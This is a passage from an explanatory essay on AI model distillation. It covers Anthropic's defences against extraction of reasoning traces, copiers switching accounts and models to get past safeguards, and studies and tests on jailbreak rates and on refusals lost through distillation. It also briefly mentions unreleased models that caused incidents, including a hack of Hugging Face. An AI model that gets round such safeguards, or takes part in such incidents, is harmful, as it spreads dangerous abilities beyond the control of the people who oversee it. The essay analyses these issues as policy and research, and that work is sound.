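In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of data copiers were harvesting by around 90 to 99%. They concentrate on reasoning traces, which it considers the most valuable part of the output. Claude already gave customers a summary in place of the full trace, but copiers had found ways to recover the original. 许 describes three layers of protection:

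- New restrictions limit what customers can do with the hidden reasoning. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with the newest models, older models cannot read newer models' traces, and the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that requested it.
- Classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary, block attempts to extract the reasoning.
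- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

The defences also affect legitimate customers, some of whom have had to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 wrongful blocks in every ten million legitimate requests. The company also says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It acknowledges that this gives AI companies a reason not to act against copiers, who are paying customers too.

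The 90 to 99% figure covers only reasoning tokens, not ordinary answers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as referring to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the company can count only the extraction it detects.

What remains after such a cut could still be useful to a copier. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would be left, which is more than the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Reinforcement learning may also make up for much of what a student loses by learning from summaries. I still expect the defences to raise the cost of copying considerably, especially for a company that needs a steady supply of traces from each new model.

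Copiers can also get around a company's defences by switching accounts or models. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Zhipu tried to collect examples of cybersecurity work from Claude Fable, but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results. It turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A company's defences therefore do more to protect its own model than to stop the capability from being copied, as long as a competitor sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

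The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts, which would help against large-scale copying. The agencies also recommend subtly changing answers to suspected copiers so that the text is less useful for training. That seems riskier than blocking them, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

### US policy

In April 2026 the White House made modest promises to share information with the companies, help develop good defensive practices and "explore" ways of holding foreign copiers accountable. It did not object to distillation as such. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, called legitimate distillation vital to making open models.

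The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may be better at punishing copying than stopping it. He would rather have the government help companies identify fraudulent accounts and give them clearer protection from antitrust law when they share information. He opposes any new property right in model outputs, partly because AI companies have themselves learned from public writing, open software and published research.

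Anthropic has asked lawmakers to penalise the companies directly, noting that Alibaba operates in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Penalties would avoid some of the difficulty of enforcing a contract abroad, but they conflict with trade policy. In June, the administration held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

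Uren thinks the government briefly had one measure that would probably have kept copiers out, its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They would have worked only because they kept out practically everyone else too. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

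## What Alpaca means for decisions to publish or withhold

Taori and colleagues at Stanford released so much of Alpaca to give academics a capable model they could study. They argued that many people now used models that made up facts and repeated stereotypes, but that academics could not study these faults properly because no model they could easily obtain came close to text-davinci-003. With a shared model, dataset and code, a researcher could change one part, train again and see what difference it made.

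The team thought that publishing the recipe would show that such a model was feasible, which would help people with bad intentions as well as good ones but might also prompt others to work on defences. It judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. It also argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and training code would add "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple.

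The first part of this argument is fairly convincing. Wang and colleagues had published Self-Instruct in 2022, LLaMA's weights were already circulating, and outsiders such as Willison were asking what fine-tuning would cost. Someone else would probably have published a similar result soon.

How much risk the other assets added depends on who used them. They saved a laboratory that already trained models about $600 and some work. Someone who has never trained a model can't use a recipe, but needs little more than finished weights that run on a laptop. Hobbyists were in between, since many could run a training script on their own graphics card. Stanford's dataset spared them from generating their own data and from agreeing to OpenAI's terms.

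Stanford's release of the weight difference in April probably added little risk, because other people had already published their own versions. But they could do this so quickly largely because Stanford had published its data, which helped make the team's claim true. The same reasoning would be much less reassuring for a model capable of serious harm, since far more people can run a finished model than can train one.

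Closing the demo could still keep out people who had only a web browser, and it stopped Stanford's servers from producing spam or disinformation, but it had no effect on anyone with a copy of the model.

### Alpaca's dependence on LLaMA

Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca depended "directly and critically" on earlier work, and they thanked both Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution was easier to replace, because GPT-3 had already improved by learning from its own text, and open projects such as Open Assistant were working on their own instruction-following models. Nobody could have replaced LLaMA for $600, and in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments a better base model helped more than extra text from ChatGPT. Meta's release therefore probably did more than OpenAI's API to make Alpaca possible, although the debate that followed was mostly about OpenAI.

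As Yudkowsky had argued, a rival with a comparable base model can cheaply copy a closed developer's later training. Whether rivals get such a model depends partly on other companies, so withholding weights protects a developer less once another company publishes its own.

This argument can support two opposite conclusions, and Alpaca's history fits both. One is that withholding is futile, because somebody will publish a good base model sooner or later and secrecy mainly hurts researchers. The other is that governments or companies need to restrict both base models and access to strong teacher models, because imitators can get around a restriction on only one of them.

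The disagreement is largely about whether everyone able to train a strong base model could be persuaded or forced to withhold its weights. No rule could reliably stop eight people from spending $600 to imitate a model, but far fewer organisations have enough chips to train a base model like LLaMA. Some of those organisations are Chinese companies that publish their weights and that American rules do not easily reach. Withholding a model no better than theirs therefore looks futile.

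Their models are better at some things than others, though. UK and US government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the open model that Moonshot released in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. One part of the test used 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

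For this skill, closed weights still gave some protection in mid-2026. A criminal choosing between the models would find a smaller difference than the one in the scores, because the testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions.

### Degrees of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which appeared the month before Alpaca, describes release as a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access, APIs and downloadable models in between. More open release lets more outsiders examine a model but gives the developer less control over how people use it.

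In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued for a middle course between publishing a model and withholding it. Developers would let people use the model at arm's length, restrict harmful uses, and prevent users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. An API stops customers from modifying the weights, but Alpaca showed that customers could use the text it returns to build a rough substitute and modify that as they liked.

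The scale is more useful when applied separately to each thing a company releases. OpenAI kept its model's weights closed, but Stanford made 52,000 of the model's answers freely available.

| What outsiders receive | What they can do with it | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | Repeat it with their own data, chips and base model | Nothing |
| Answers through an API | Use the model and train a student on its text | Future access, but not text already sent |
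| Full reasoning traces through an API | Train a student on the working as well as the answers | Future access, and whether to keep showing traces |
| Weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Very little beyond the terms of a licence |

A published method can be more useful than its place in the table suggests. DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason through reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. Any company with a strong base model and enough chips could use that description, but it was of little use to a hobbyist, who would gain far more from the finished weights.

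Supporters of openness mostly appeal to science and competition. Taori and colleagues thought that real progress on the models' faults required academics to take part, and that academics needed common materials to check one another's results. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, strongly criticises Chinese copying but accepts that ordinary distillation is good for competition and helps developers with less money. Han Shuo, a Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung cites, goes much further and wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object, as a remedy for "malicious monopolies".

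Anthropic argues for restriction on security grounds. It says American companies build protections to stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that copying a model spreads its abilities without those protections. Authoritarian governments could then use these abilities for surveillance, disinformation and hacking. If the copier also publishes the copy's weights, the abilities spread beyond any one government's control.

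Cheung found some evidence of military interest in Chinese research papers. In one, members of a Chinese military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarised computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 did. Summarising code is a fairly modest ability, and some of the other evidence is weaker than Cheung suggests. He presents one paper as being about hiding distillation attacks, but judging by its title, it is about a different problem, planting backdoors in models that several parties train together. Cheung calls the role of distilling Western models in Chinese AI problematic but "not decisive".

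The arguments for publishing and for withholding are largely about different models. Alpaca was a good subject for research and too weak to help much with making a weapon, so the argument for publishing it does not easily apply to a model that can break into computer networks.

### Safeguards in copied models

In February 2026, Anthropic said that copies were unlikely to keep the original model's protections. By September, it was saying more firmly that its safeguards "do not transfer". In October, it said that companies had, in practice, released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards", but this describes what the companies chose to do rather than what distillation does to a model.

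Some safeguards are outside the model, such as classifiers that block requests and checks on customers' identity. A copier buys only the model's text, so Anthropic is clearly right that the copy lacks these safeguards. Others are behaviors that the model learned in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon. These appear in the text, so a model trained on it might learn them, much as the models in Gudibande and colleagues' study became less toxic by imitating ChatGPT.

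*Imprinting* (2026) reports that students pick up such tendencies. Its researchers trained small student models on answers from versions of a larger teacher model that differed in how willing they were to accept harm in pursuit of a goal. Students of a harm-accepting teacher chose a harmful tool more often than students of a harm-avoiding one, and the teacher's influence persisted even when the researchers filtered or rewrote the training text. Further fine-tuning on safety examples made the students less inclined to avoid harm and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

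Refusals seem more fragile. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made student models better at those tasks but also more likely to answer harmful requests they would previously have refused.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes a deliberate attempt to pass a teacher model's safety on to student models. Only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, but all the students became easier to jailbreak in the main experiments. For one of them, Meta's Llama 3 8B, the jailbreak success rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%, and repeated runs showed that this could easily be chance. These experiments trained a small set of additional weights on each student, so the effect might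 be larger or smaller in a company's full-scale training.

A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that a student model learns the habits shown in its training examples and loses some of the habits missing from them. Someone who copies a model by collecting programming sessions will collect few refusals, so the student may refuse less often. Anthropic also says, without giving figures, that its own research found distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning is useful in any subject.

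Tests of finished Chinese models are consistent with Anthropic's claim but do not show that copying is the cause. NIST, the US standards agency, used a common jailbreak on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, a version of R1, and the model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The US comparison models responded to 8%. NIST also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the UK and US tests. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign mentions only Claude Opus.

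DeepSeek and Moonshot may have put less effort into safety. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 appears to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, according to NIST (2026), even though Anthropic accuses Zhipu of copying too. That suggests a developer's own safety work can make a difference. NIST adds that people who run open weights on their own machines can bypass the safeguards, so if a copier publishes its weights, the refusals its model inherited will do little to stop a determined criminal, though they may still affect what ordinary users see.

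Alpaca had no safety training of its own. Taori and colleagues said they had "not designed adequate safety measures", and gave this as one reason for limiting the model to academic research.

### Hidden traces, restricted models and internal models

Since 2023 the leading American companies have restricted more of what they share, which has made some outside research harder. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning traces, probably for fear of distillation, and that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on them. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 traces, for example, would not be possible with Gemini's API today. Researchers can still read the full traces of open models such as R1, but they cannot easily check whether the strongest closed models reason in the same way.

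Measures against copying also make ordinary research harder. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because copiers often used them to open fraudulent accounts. As a result, some of the people best placed to examine Claude independently now face more scrutiny. For new API accounts, the limits on editing conversations also rule out a natural way to test how Claude responds to changed circumstances. Customers may also have to pay for legitimate requests that the classifiers block, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

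Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. This is some evidence that restricting access prevents copying, although the company can report only attempts it notices. The restriction also prevents researchers outside the selected organisations from testing the model themselves, so they have to rely on what Anthropic and its partners publish.

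Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff are debating this, and that some think training should stop as well. Their main worry is that nobody yet knows how to control these models. But an internal model would also be very hard to distil, since outsiders could not buy its answers.

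An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models have already caused several serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which gives this claim some support. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Outside researchers would lose the most if companies kept their models internal. In 2023 an academic who could not see text-davinci-003's weights could still pay for its answers and study them. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies sell products that draw on an internal model, for fields such as science and mathematics. Researchers could then examine the results the company chose to provide, but would have little chance to look for faults in the model itself.
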